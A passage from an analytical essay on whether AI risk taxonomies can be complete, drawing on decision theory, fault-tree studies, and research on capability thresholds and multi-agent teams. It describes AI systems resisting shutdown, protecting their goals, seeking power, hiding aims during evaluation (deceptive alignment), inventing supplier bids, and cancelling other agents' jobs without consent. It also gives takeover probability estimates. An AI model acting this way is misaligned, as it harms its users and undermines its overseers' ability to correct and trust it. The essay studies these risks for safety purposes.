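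One of their examples, simplified here, is Columbus's voyage. Suppose he could sail west or around Africa, and either voyage would end with him reaching India or turning back. Two acts with two possible consequences each give 2² = 4 states. If he learns that a voyage might also end at an unknown continent, his awareness expands to 3² = 9 states, the original four and five new ones. If he instead learns of a third route but no new consequence, his awareness undergoes refinement, in which each of the original four states splits in two, giving 2³ = 8.

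New technology can cause familiar consequences in a new way, or it can have consequences nobody has seen before. Karni and Vierø describe the nuclear chain reaction as a new way to produce electricity and explosions, both of which people already knew. Syphilis, by contrast, was a new consequence of sex for Europeans.

Whether a new risk expands a taxonomy depends partly on whether the taxonomy has an "other" class. If a taxonomy has neither an "other" class nor one for price coordination between AI agents, adding price coordination expands it. If it does have an "other" class, the same discovery splits that class into price coordination and everything still unnamed. De Canson regards all growth in awareness as this kind of refinement. The discovery is equally surprising in both cases, but the probabilities need different corrections.

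### What a new class does to the old probabilities

Suppose a regulator sorts serious AI incidents into misuse, mistakes and misalignment, and gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that the next one will fall into each class. The regulator then reads about structural risks, which fit none of the three, and gives them a probability of 0.2. The probabilities of the original three classes must now add up to 0.8 instead of 1.

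Karni and Vierø's answer, which they call reverse Bayesianism, is to take probability from the old classes in proportion to their size. If P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then for any two old classes A and B:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

The regulator multiplies each old probability by 0.8 and gets 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. Misuse is still five-thirds as likely as a mistake. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new class should receive, so the regulator has to choose the 0.2 on other grounds.

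A regulator who had kept 0.10 in "other" from the start could leave the figures for the known classes unchanged. If structural risks seemed to warrant 0.06, the regulator would take it from the 0.10.

| Class | Without "other": before | After | With "other": before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mistakes | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Misalignment | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
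| Structural risks | none | 0.20 | none | 0.06 |
| Other | none | none | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The second list is more stable, which matters if the regulator has already allocated staff and money using the old figures. But it is stable only because "other" was large enough. If the figure for structural risks had been 0.20 there too, "other" would have been too small to cover it, and the figures for the known classes would have had to shrink.

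Learning of a new class sometimes reveals something about the old ones, so keeping their ratios fixed is not always as cautious as it looks. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. That would be an innocent explanation for the lie, so you can rationally consider an affair less likely than before relative to the other old possibility, that they are just warm friends.

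Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a deeper objection. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also assign 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Under reverse Bayesianism, "Bob" and "a tenant" keep their old ratio, so they must remain equally likely. But "a tenant" now includes both Bob and the other tenant, so the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero, even though you have just recognised it as a possibility.

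Steele and Stefánsson had proposed a restriction that helps in this case. It applies the rule only to pairs of possibilities whose relative probability the discovery does not affect. "The landlord" and "Bob" then stay equally probable, but both can become less probable once the other tenant is included. The probability that the singer is a tenant rises above 0.5, which seems right.

Mahtani then describes a second case with the same structure. You are about to see the toss of a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You learn that some coins show Stonehenge there instead. If "heads" and "lion" had to stay equally probable, as "the landlord" and "Bob" did, the probability of heads would have to fall below 0.5 to leave some for Stonehenge. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 0.5, and only the probability of a lion should fall. Mahtani concludes that no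 plausible restriction of the rule gives the right answer in every case. The answer depends on attitudes that people already had, but hadn't spelled out, towards possibilities they were unaware of.

Makers of taxonomies can face the same problem. Suppose a company gives fraud a probability of 0.3, thinking only of human fraudsters, and then learns that AI agents invent supplier bids. If the 0.3 came from a count of all past fraud losses, whoever caused them, the case is like the coin, and the company should divide the 0.3 between people and agents. If the company added up the kinds of dishonest people it knew about, the case is like the flat, and the total should probably rise. The taxonomy looks the same in both cases, so the company needs a record of how it arrived at the figure.

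Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by dividing the process into two stages. A person first works out how the new possibility changes the set of possibilities, and only then decides how much to believe in each. A rule like reverse Bayesianism would belong to the second stage. In the fraud example, the company would first settle what its old class "fraud" had covered before it changed any numbers.

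### The car that would not start

All of this assumes that people can judge roughly how much belongs in "other". The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* by asking people to judge a fault tree for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and the figures.

The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Each branch listed more specific causes, such as a loose connection or an empty tank. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". The participants, all college students, imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

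The researchers showed the full tree to 93 students. A second group of 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third group of 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers told every group that the branches "probably don't cover all possibilities". Students who noticed that branches were missing should have added the share of failures from those branches to "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 39% of failures to starting, ignition and mischief together and 7.8% to "all other problems", so the second group's figure for "all other problems" should have been about 46.8%, but it was 14%.

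The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Participants | Missing branches | Number | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | none | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | none | 13 | 6.0% | |
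| Mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students gave "other" about a third of the share it should have had, and the mechanics gave it about half. Most of the missing share went to the branches people could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% in the second group of students. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. A gap in a list can therefore make people underestimate the total risk as well as the share outside the list.

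Few mechanics took part, and the "correct" figures are other people's estimates rather than repair records. But the shortfalls are large, and the task was easier than the one facing makers of AI taxonomies. Drivers know that cars have ignition systems, and the mechanics repaired them for a living. Both groups overlooked causes they could have named if asked. The "other" category in an AI taxonomy also has to cover risks that nobody can name.

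Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the shortfall. The first was availability: people judge causes by how easily they come to mind, so they underweight causes that the tree doesn't prompt them to think of. The second was ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to. If someone files a faulty starter under "battery", for instance, the share for "battery" grows and the share for "other" shrinks. The third was credibility: people might assume that whoever drew the tree had included everything important.

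They varied how credible the story behind the tree was. Separately, they observed which causes people came up with and how people sorted causes into branches. Availability was a broad threat to people's estimates, and ambiguity made the estimates worse wherever a tree's designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although people had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain.

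If this carries over to AI taxonomies, a disclaimer that the list may be incomplete won't do much. The students' instructions included such a warning, and the shortfall did not come from trusting the tree too much. It would probably help more to have people write down possible failures before they see the list, and to define each class clearly enough that they don't file new risks under old headings.

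### What a residual class needs

A residual class needs an estimate of its size, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people shouldn't estimate it by intuition. Asking for a range instead of a single figure only partly solves the problem. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value lies outside it 20% to 50% of the time. Experts can do badly too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges contained it.

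A track record is a better starting point for estimating the probability of "other". Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine and who have beliefs about how likely such discoveries are. According to Steele and Stefánsson, other economists base that probability on how often a person has been caught unaware. The makers of a taxonomy could likewise count how many of last year's incidents fitted no class at the time, or use statistical methods that estimate unseen kinds. If 10 of 100 incidents fitted none, 0.10 is a defensible first figure for "other", provided next year's systems resemble last year's.

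Someone also needs to be responsible for the "other" category. The head of security will look into a privacy breach, but an incident under "other" is by definition outside everyone's speciality. Someone has to compare these incidents and check whether several have the same cause. That person will need a budget too, because organisations ordinarily divide money by named risk, which leaves none for "other".

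An organisation should have a rule for when to create a new class from cases in "other". The rule might require three incidents with a common cause, or a single very serious one. Without a rule, the organisation can leave awkward cases in "other" indefinitely, where no one tests for them. The rule should also cover how to adjust the figure for "other" afterwards. In the regulator's second list, "other" fell from 0.10 to 0.04 when structural risks got their own class. This assumes that one discovery leaves fewer to make, which is reasonable if new classes are rare. But if the regulator has had to add three in a year, the list was less complete than it seemed, and "other" should go back up to 0.10 or higher.

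## Whether greater capability brings new kinds of risk

Counting last year's unclassified incidents is a good way to estimate the size of the "other" category only if next year's systems fail in much the same ways. Greater capability might only make existing kinds of risk larger, in which case a good taxonomy written today would also suit a superintelligence. But some risks might appear only once a system has certain abilities, and then the list will keep growing as systems become more capable.

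The amplification thesis is that systems at every capability level can pose the same kinds of risk, and only the probability and severity of each kind change. The threshold view is that new kinds of risk appear as capability rises. If the amplification thesis is true, a taxonomy that is complete at Level 2 is complete at every level.

### Fixed causes with growing effects

The amplification thesis rests on three premises:

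- Every risk has a cause in some functional part of the system, such as the part that represents its goals.
- Every possible system has the same functional parts.
- Greater capability changes how often those parts fail and how much damage follows, but adds no new way of failing.

Two proposals from an internet forum on AI alignment come close to this view. One sorts risks by which part of the system is deficient.

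| Part | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Goals | The system pursues a stand-in for what its designers wanted |
| Boundaries | It exceeds its authority or fails to defer to a person |
| World model | It misses the long-term effects of an action |
| Self-model | It overestimates its own competence |
| Internal stability | It switches between incompatible objectives |

Familiar dangers then come from combinations of deficiencies. For example, an AI might copy itself to other computers because it has both a faulty goal and weak boundaries. Five deficiencies can occur alone or together in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways, so a short list might cover many disasters.

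The author doesn't try to prove that there are only five, and deliberately leaves out misuse and failures of governance, so a hacker's attack on a power grid using an AI that works perfectly falls outside all 31 combinations. The author also accepts that new risks often emerge as systems become more capable, but attributes this to people's slowness to understand the systems rather than to capability itself, which is a weaker claim than the amplification thesis.

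The other proposal places systems on three axes. "Beingness" is roughly how far a system persists and maintains itself over time, "cognition" is how it handles information, and "intelligence" is how competent it is. The axes have seven, seven and eight capabilities, which gives 392 combinations. The author had two language models group all the combinations by how they could fail, criticise each other's groups and agree on one list. The author then revised the list with a model's help and adjusted it to fit existing research.

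The final list has 12 families of risk, including manipulation, refusal of correction, and misuse. Intelligence mainly amplifies them. For example, a very capable system that doesn't persist may state falsehoods confidently, while a less capable one that persists may resist correction. The list has no separate classes for self-replication and large-scale resource acquisition, because the author regards them as extensions or combinations of the 12 families. The author also says the list doesn't include every alignment risk.

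Going through 392 combinations doesn't show that 12 families are enough. Each combination has only one capability from each axis. Unless each capability includes the ones before it on its axis, a system could have any of 2²² (about 4.2 million) sets of the 22 capabilities, and two capabilities from the same axis might interact. The language models had presumably learned from existing writing about AI risk, so their groups are weak evidence that this writing has no gaps.

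The scheme gives each family of risks a threshold, the position on the axes where the author thinks those risks become possible. Deceptive alignment, for example, in which a system behaves well under evaluation while hiding other aims, requires extreme intelligence.

One premise of the amplification thesis is that every risk starts in a faulty part. This fits badly with the 2010 flash crash, where the damage came from the way many programs interacted.

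Systems also differ in their parts. The protein program AlphaFold has no model of itself, so it can't have an inaccurate one. It is more natural to treat having a self-model as a threshold, below which a system can't be wrong about itself, than to count the lack of one as a deficiency. Counting it as a deficiency would put every pocket calculator in that class, and testers would learn nothing from it.

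### Dangers that do not depend on design

Instrumental convergence is a better-known argument for fixed kinds of danger, and it needs no list of parts. It is the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate steps useful. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives", tendencies that he expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have unless something explicitly counteracted them.

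Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It has a reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help it in every future game. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a change would spoil those games, and to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then win no more games. Extra computers and energy would help it play better, and nothing in its goal counts against hurting people to get them. Omohundro holds that the same pressures apply whether engineers build the robot from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

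The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea further. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his main categories as preserving oneself, keeping one's goals intact, improving one's thinking, seeking better technology, and acquiring resources. These would make attractive classes for a taxonomy because an assessor could use them without knowing how a system works or what its final goals are.

The main dispute is over how much follows from the fact that something is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

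- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

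Other philosophers have tested the idea with decision theory. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asked what an agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires as they are. According to *The Veto Variable*, he also found a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, but would give no better than even odds that the agent promotes its own survival.

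In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds the claim that power is a convergent goal at least partly true. He thinks it may predict little, however, because people often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its final goals. The prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, so its usefulness depends partly on capability, since few systems are strong enough to have that chance.

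These objections matter more for forecasting than for building a taxonomy. A taxonomy should include power-seeking if it is possible, even if very few systems ever seek power. But to establish that the list is complete, someone would also have to show that every serious danger from a goal-directed system involves one of the convergent goals. The email assistant that taught its users to fear one another is a counterexample, because it caused harm across a whole society without protecting itself or acquiring anything.

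### Risks that appear at thresholds

Much of the threshold view comes from Arbital, a reference website on AI alignment written largely by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists abilities that could create new safety problems. The simplest example is a system that resists being switched off. It would need strategic awareness, which means knowing that it is a computer with an off-switch and that it is less likely to achieve its goals if someone uses the switch. It would also need to plan across domains, working backwards from a goal through steps that require different kinds of knowledge.

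Yudkowsky compares narrow AI systems to bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. A system limited in this way might know a lot about computer memory and mobile phones without seeing that it could use the memory to escape through a phone.

Other abilities on the list bring other problems. A system that understands human psychology well enough could manipulate people, or guess what behaviour its operators hope to see, then display it. Some of the thresholds, including strategic awareness, don't depend on how capable people are, but others do, such as the point at which a system can devise plans that people would not think of.

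The two views are more similar than they seem, because gradual improvement can produce something very like a threshold. To resist shutdown, a system must meet every one of several requirements, as with an AND gate in a fault tree. Suppose a dangerous act requires n independent abilities, and a system has a probability p of using each one successfully. The probability of the act is then pⁿ.

| Success rate for each ability | Two abilities needed | Five abilities needed |
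|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% |

A defender of the amplification thesis could say that nothing new happened as p rose from 10% to 90%, but testers would find it hard to tell a very small risk from one that doesn't exist yet. A test of 12,000 prompts, as many as AILuminate uses, would have an 89% chance of missing a failure that occurs 0.001% of the time.

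In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes a similar build-up. It argues that more capable AIs are more likely to work secretly against their developers, do more important work with less supervision, and are better able to gain power if they try. Assuming the developer makes no special effort to prevent hidden misalignment, Redwood Research estimates that the danger from AIs that triple the speed of AI research is roughly equivalent to a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. This rises to about 5% for AIs that make research ten times faster and 25% for AIs just able to automate it fully. Redwood Research calls these numbers very uncertain. The kind of risk stays the same, but a hundredfold increase would call for very different precautions.

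Morris and colleagues, who devised the six-level capability scale, state the threshold view more directly in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They say that progress towards superintelligence introduces new misuse, alignment and structural risks. They also define levels of autonomy and, for each one, give the capability level likely to make it practical and examples of the risks it introduces.

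| Role of the AI | Capability likely to make it practical | Example risks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| Consultant | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| Collaborator | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| Expert | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a decline in people's sense of being exceptional |
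| Agent | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Some of these are not really new kinds of risk. Mass job losses, for example, look like a larger version of the disruption of industries. The table also had a class for misalignment but placed it several levels too high. The vending agent's invented bids already look like misalignment, even though the shop-keeping agents of 2026 were far from Exceptional AGI.

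Part of the reason is that people can give a system more autonomy than its abilities justify. Morris and colleagues say that capability makes new roles possible but doesn't determine which one people choose. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and treats autonomy as a design decision that can be considered separately from capability. It describes five roles for the user, from operator to observer, and proposes certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy. On this view, K depends on at least capability and autonomy, so a taxonomy might cover chatbots at every capability level and still miss risks from agents.

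*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) gives memory poisoning and tool misuse as examples. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information in what an agent stores for later use. Filtering the agent's inputs is not enough to prevent either problem. A system without memory or tools can't fail in these ways.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) finds that some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy, while others increase with autonomy. It also finds that greater autonomy brings benefits as well as dangers in some areas.

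Capability can also remove risks. Morris and colleagues expect that Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes on tasks. Thorstad makes a similar point about systems that learn the wrong goal, such as a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent learned to value the keys too, and in places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks a model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to do this, and he notes that GPT-4o readily explained why hoarding keys would be a mistake.

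That evidence is limited, because a system may describe the right action and then do something else. The model that made up supplier bids could presumably have explained why fraud is wrong. But if some risks disappear as capability grows, a taxonomy written only for superintelligence would leave out clumsy errors that matter now. A taxonomy for every level has to cover every risk in K(0) through K(5), including those that exist only at low levels of capability.

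### Strategies that people cannot foresee

Somebody has already thought of each threshold described so far. A more serious problem for a complete taxonomy is that a capable system may find strategies nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A modern chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the chessboard, but the novice can easily contain it in the wider world because the program can't act outside the game.

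The condition depends on the domain as well as on the agent. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich if people can't search all the best strategies and the known rules don't let them easily rule out particular events. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, since anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw against a superintelligence. Human psychology, the internet and the real world are all rich. Yudkowsky points out that even a system less competent than people overall can surprise them by searching a part of a rich domain that they find difficult.

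In the strong form, people would not recognise a strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but would not see why a sketch of an air conditioner should work. *Strong uncontainability* explains that they would need to know how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

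Suppose an 11th-century official had tried to list every way to cool a house, with classes for shade, water and moving somewhere colder. The air conditioner would fit none of these classes, and the official could not have fixed the list by working more carefully with the knowledge of the time.

Nobody knows how often AI systems will be uncontainable in the strong sense, and *Strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides. People keep finding surprising ways to influence one another, which suggests that human psychology allows for more that we haven't found. People in every earlier century lacked knowledge that later generations used, and it would be odd if we were the first to know all the laws of nature.

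People understand some domains well enough to rule out certain strategies. Given what is known about chemistry, even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The apparent absence of alien civilisations is also weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, which would make their absence harder to explain. But nobody knows the limits of persuasion, so these examples offer little help there.

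### Yampolskiy's argument that AI is unpredictable

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this into a general proof. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take to achieve its goals, even if they know what the goals are. The proof runs as follows:

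1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. This would make the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The weakest step in the proof is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as a system must be equally smart. A reader of the Arbital page on Vinge's Principle objected that someone could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its calculations on paper, although this would take impractically long. The page partly avoids this objection by referring to prediction without machine aid. But safety teams have machine aid, including other AI systems, and the proof does not cover what they could predict with it.

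Even if every step is sound, the proof shows at most that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Someone might still predict 99 out of 100, and anyone can predict its answer to 2 + 2 if it is trying to answer correctly. Yampolskiy himself says that statistical prediction can still be better than random.

A taxonomy also requires much less than exact prediction. Let A be the set of actions a system might take and g(a) the class that action a belongs to. If g(a) is the same for every action in A, people know the class for certain without knowing which action to expect. For example, every way a trading system could lose its owner's money is a financial loss, so people can classify the loss without knowing how it will happen. Yampolskiy cites a related result by Israeli and Goldenfeld that some physical processes are predictable when described more coarsely, even though nobody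 can work out their details by a shortcut.

He concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. This doesn't follow from the proof. A strong chess program is unpredictable to a novice but harmless, because none of its moves can hurt anyone. To prove that danger is unavoidable, he would also have to show that some of the AI's available actions are dangerous and that nobody can block them. That may well be true of a superintelligence connected to the internet.

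### Foreseeing the result without the moves

The usual reply to unpredictability is that people can often foresee where a capable system will end up without foreseeing how it will get there. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a state in which people become less sure of an agent's moves and more sure of the outcome as the agent gets smarter. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win.

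A thought experiment on the same page shows how this is possible. You are playing chess against Deep Blue and give a probability to each of its possible moves. If it has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you might give each one 5%. Another opponent, RandomBlue, picks moves at random using exactly your probabilities. Your predictions for each opponent's next move are the same, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because a move you thought unlikely probably has a strength you missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

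People can therefore know more about a smarter agent than what they can predict of its individual moves. Yampolskiy collects possible examples. Bostrom thought it possible to predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing superintelligences would follow some rules of economic rationality. Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some futures.

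The reply works well for chess because everyone knows Deep Blue's goal. With a misaligned AI, people are wrong or unsure about the goal, so they may confidently predict the wrong result. Instrumental convergence helps a little, since it suggests that the system may gather resources whatever its goal is, but Tarsney's doubts about ranking options by power apply here too.

A harder problem is that harm is often a side effect of reaching the goal. Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win without knowing which pieces it would sacrifice. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living person several tumours so that it can run medical trials. Someone who had predicted that it would find a cure might have been right and still have had no warning of the tumours.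 Predicting results is therefore useful for a risk taxonomy only if the predictions include the harm done along the way.

### Which classes fail first

Suppose a superintelligence empties a pension fund by exploiting a pattern in human psychology that people haven't discovered. How well a taxonomy covers this case depends on the criterion it uses to sort risks.

| Basis | Example of a class | Does the case fit? | When could people recognise it? |
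|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Cyber offence | Probably not | Perhaps never, if nobody understands the method |
| Cause | Faulty goal | Yes, if the system has a goal that is faulty | Before the loss, if tests can find the fault |
| Responsible actor | One accountable company | Yes, if one company made the system | Before the loss, but its harmless products get the same answer |
| Outcome | Financial loss | Yes | Once the money has gone |

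Classes based on means are likely to fail first, because a smarter system can reach the same end by a method that isn't on the list. Classes based on outcome or responsibility hold up better because people can apply them without understanding the method, but they give less warning. A tester checking for "cyber offence" knows to look for attacks on computers, whereas "financial loss" could come from almost anywhere.

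How abstract a class is matters as much as its basis. "Deception" is a means, but it is broad enough that the pension case might fit, whereas "loss from forged bank transfers" includes an outcome and would probably miss it. In describing uncontainability, Yudkowsky expects from a superintelligence "creativity that goes outside all but the most abstract boxes we imagine". Since he excepts the most abstract boxes, uncontainability does not rule out a logically complete taxonomy, provided its classes are abstract enough. It does threaten epistemic completeness, because in practice classes that broad tend to give little information about the risks they cover.

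Abstract outcome classes can also fail if people don't yet think of the outcome as a harm. Until someone considers that a machine might decode thoughts from brain signals, a list of privacy harms may have no category for it. A class such as "the loss of anything people value" would cover that case, but only once people realised they had lost something.

A late warning is still useful when people can halt the harm, as they could with the trading pause in the flash crash. If an AI permanently took control away from people, nobody could respond to the outcome, so a class of risk that people can recognise only by its outcome would be useless.

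For dangers of that kind, testing for abilities is more promising than listing methods. A tester can check whether a system understands that it has an off-switch without guessing what the system might do about the switch. Redwood Research discusses tests of whether a model is capable enough to plausibly be working against its developers in secret. Redwood expects models to reach that point well before most of the danger arrives, which would give people time to act unless capability jumps past both points at once. It is less confident of this gap if AIs continue to reason in text that people can read, because hidden misalignment might then become plausible only once AIs are very capable and have a great deal of freedom to act. However, it thinks the overall risk would be substantially lower in that case.

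## Whether new system designs escape the existing classes

Two systems at the same capability level can fail in different ways if their builders arrange them differently. Most taxonomies assume one arrangement, usually a single model with one developer and one user. AILuminate grades one reply to one prompt, and Shah and colleagues define misuse and misalignment by what "the developer" intended. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) observes that most methods for making AI safe are also designed for a single powerful system. The objection is that a taxonomy built on this assumption will miss some risks from other designs, even if no system becomes more capable.

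### Teams of agents

In a team, each agent has its own instructions and tools, and it learns what the others are doing only through messages or shared files. The agents may all be copies of the same model.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

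| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Two driving models, one trained on US rules for emergency vehicles and one on Indian rules, failed to clear a path in 77.5% of simulations, against 5% without that training |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Agents sharing a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution exhausted the resource in nearly half of all runs, even with the best model |
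| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people want them to compete | Profit margins at German petrol stations rose by 28% in two-seller markets after stations adopted pricing algorithms |

The scheme leaves out any risk that could arise "in essentially the same way" with a single AI system. It also has no failure type for harm that comes from agents' incompetence or vulnerability. Hammond and colleagues discuss these problems under risk factors, a list they say may not be exhaustive.

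Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished software on 100 more patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs an average of $1,445 per patient even if the software treats nobody else. The researchers could therefore see from the software how the agents had weighed lives against money.

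The study compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points) and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. These results show no clear trend with capability, although Hammond and colleagues had thought it reasonable to expect miscoordination to ease as AI became more capable.

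Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The evidence is limited because a Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts, all the agents were also Claude models, and the explanation was less well supported in the news task.

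Giving the agents a group chat or having them review one another's work did not reliably help. The best fix was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. With both changes, the sepsis teams did about as well as single agents.

The sepsis failure is hard to place among Shah and colleagues' four kinds of risk. Nobody misused the system. Misalignment and mistakes differ in whether the system knew it was causing harm, but in some runs one agent noticed the problem and left it alone because it lay outside its task, so it is unclear whether "the system" knew. The harm is not clearly structural either, since a single change, putting one agent in charge of safety, made a large difference. A class based on outcome, such as "physical harm to patients", covers the case but gives a tester no reason to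 examine the team as well as the model.

The question "did the system do what its user wanted?" also loses its single answer when each agent serves a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied 77 scenarios in which several users' requests competed for something they shared. They compared a coordinator, one agent serving everybody, with a team of agents that each served one user and could message the others. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

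| What the users shared | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

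In the fourth setting, where users shared food orders and travel or restaurant bookings, coordinators fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back one another's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when they could not send messages (81.0% versus 69.5%), although they could still read shared patient notes. In the shared orders and bookings, the agent that finalised the purchase had nearly always been sent the relevant request but often acted before the message entered its context. A software check that made agents read their messages before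 checkout fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without it.

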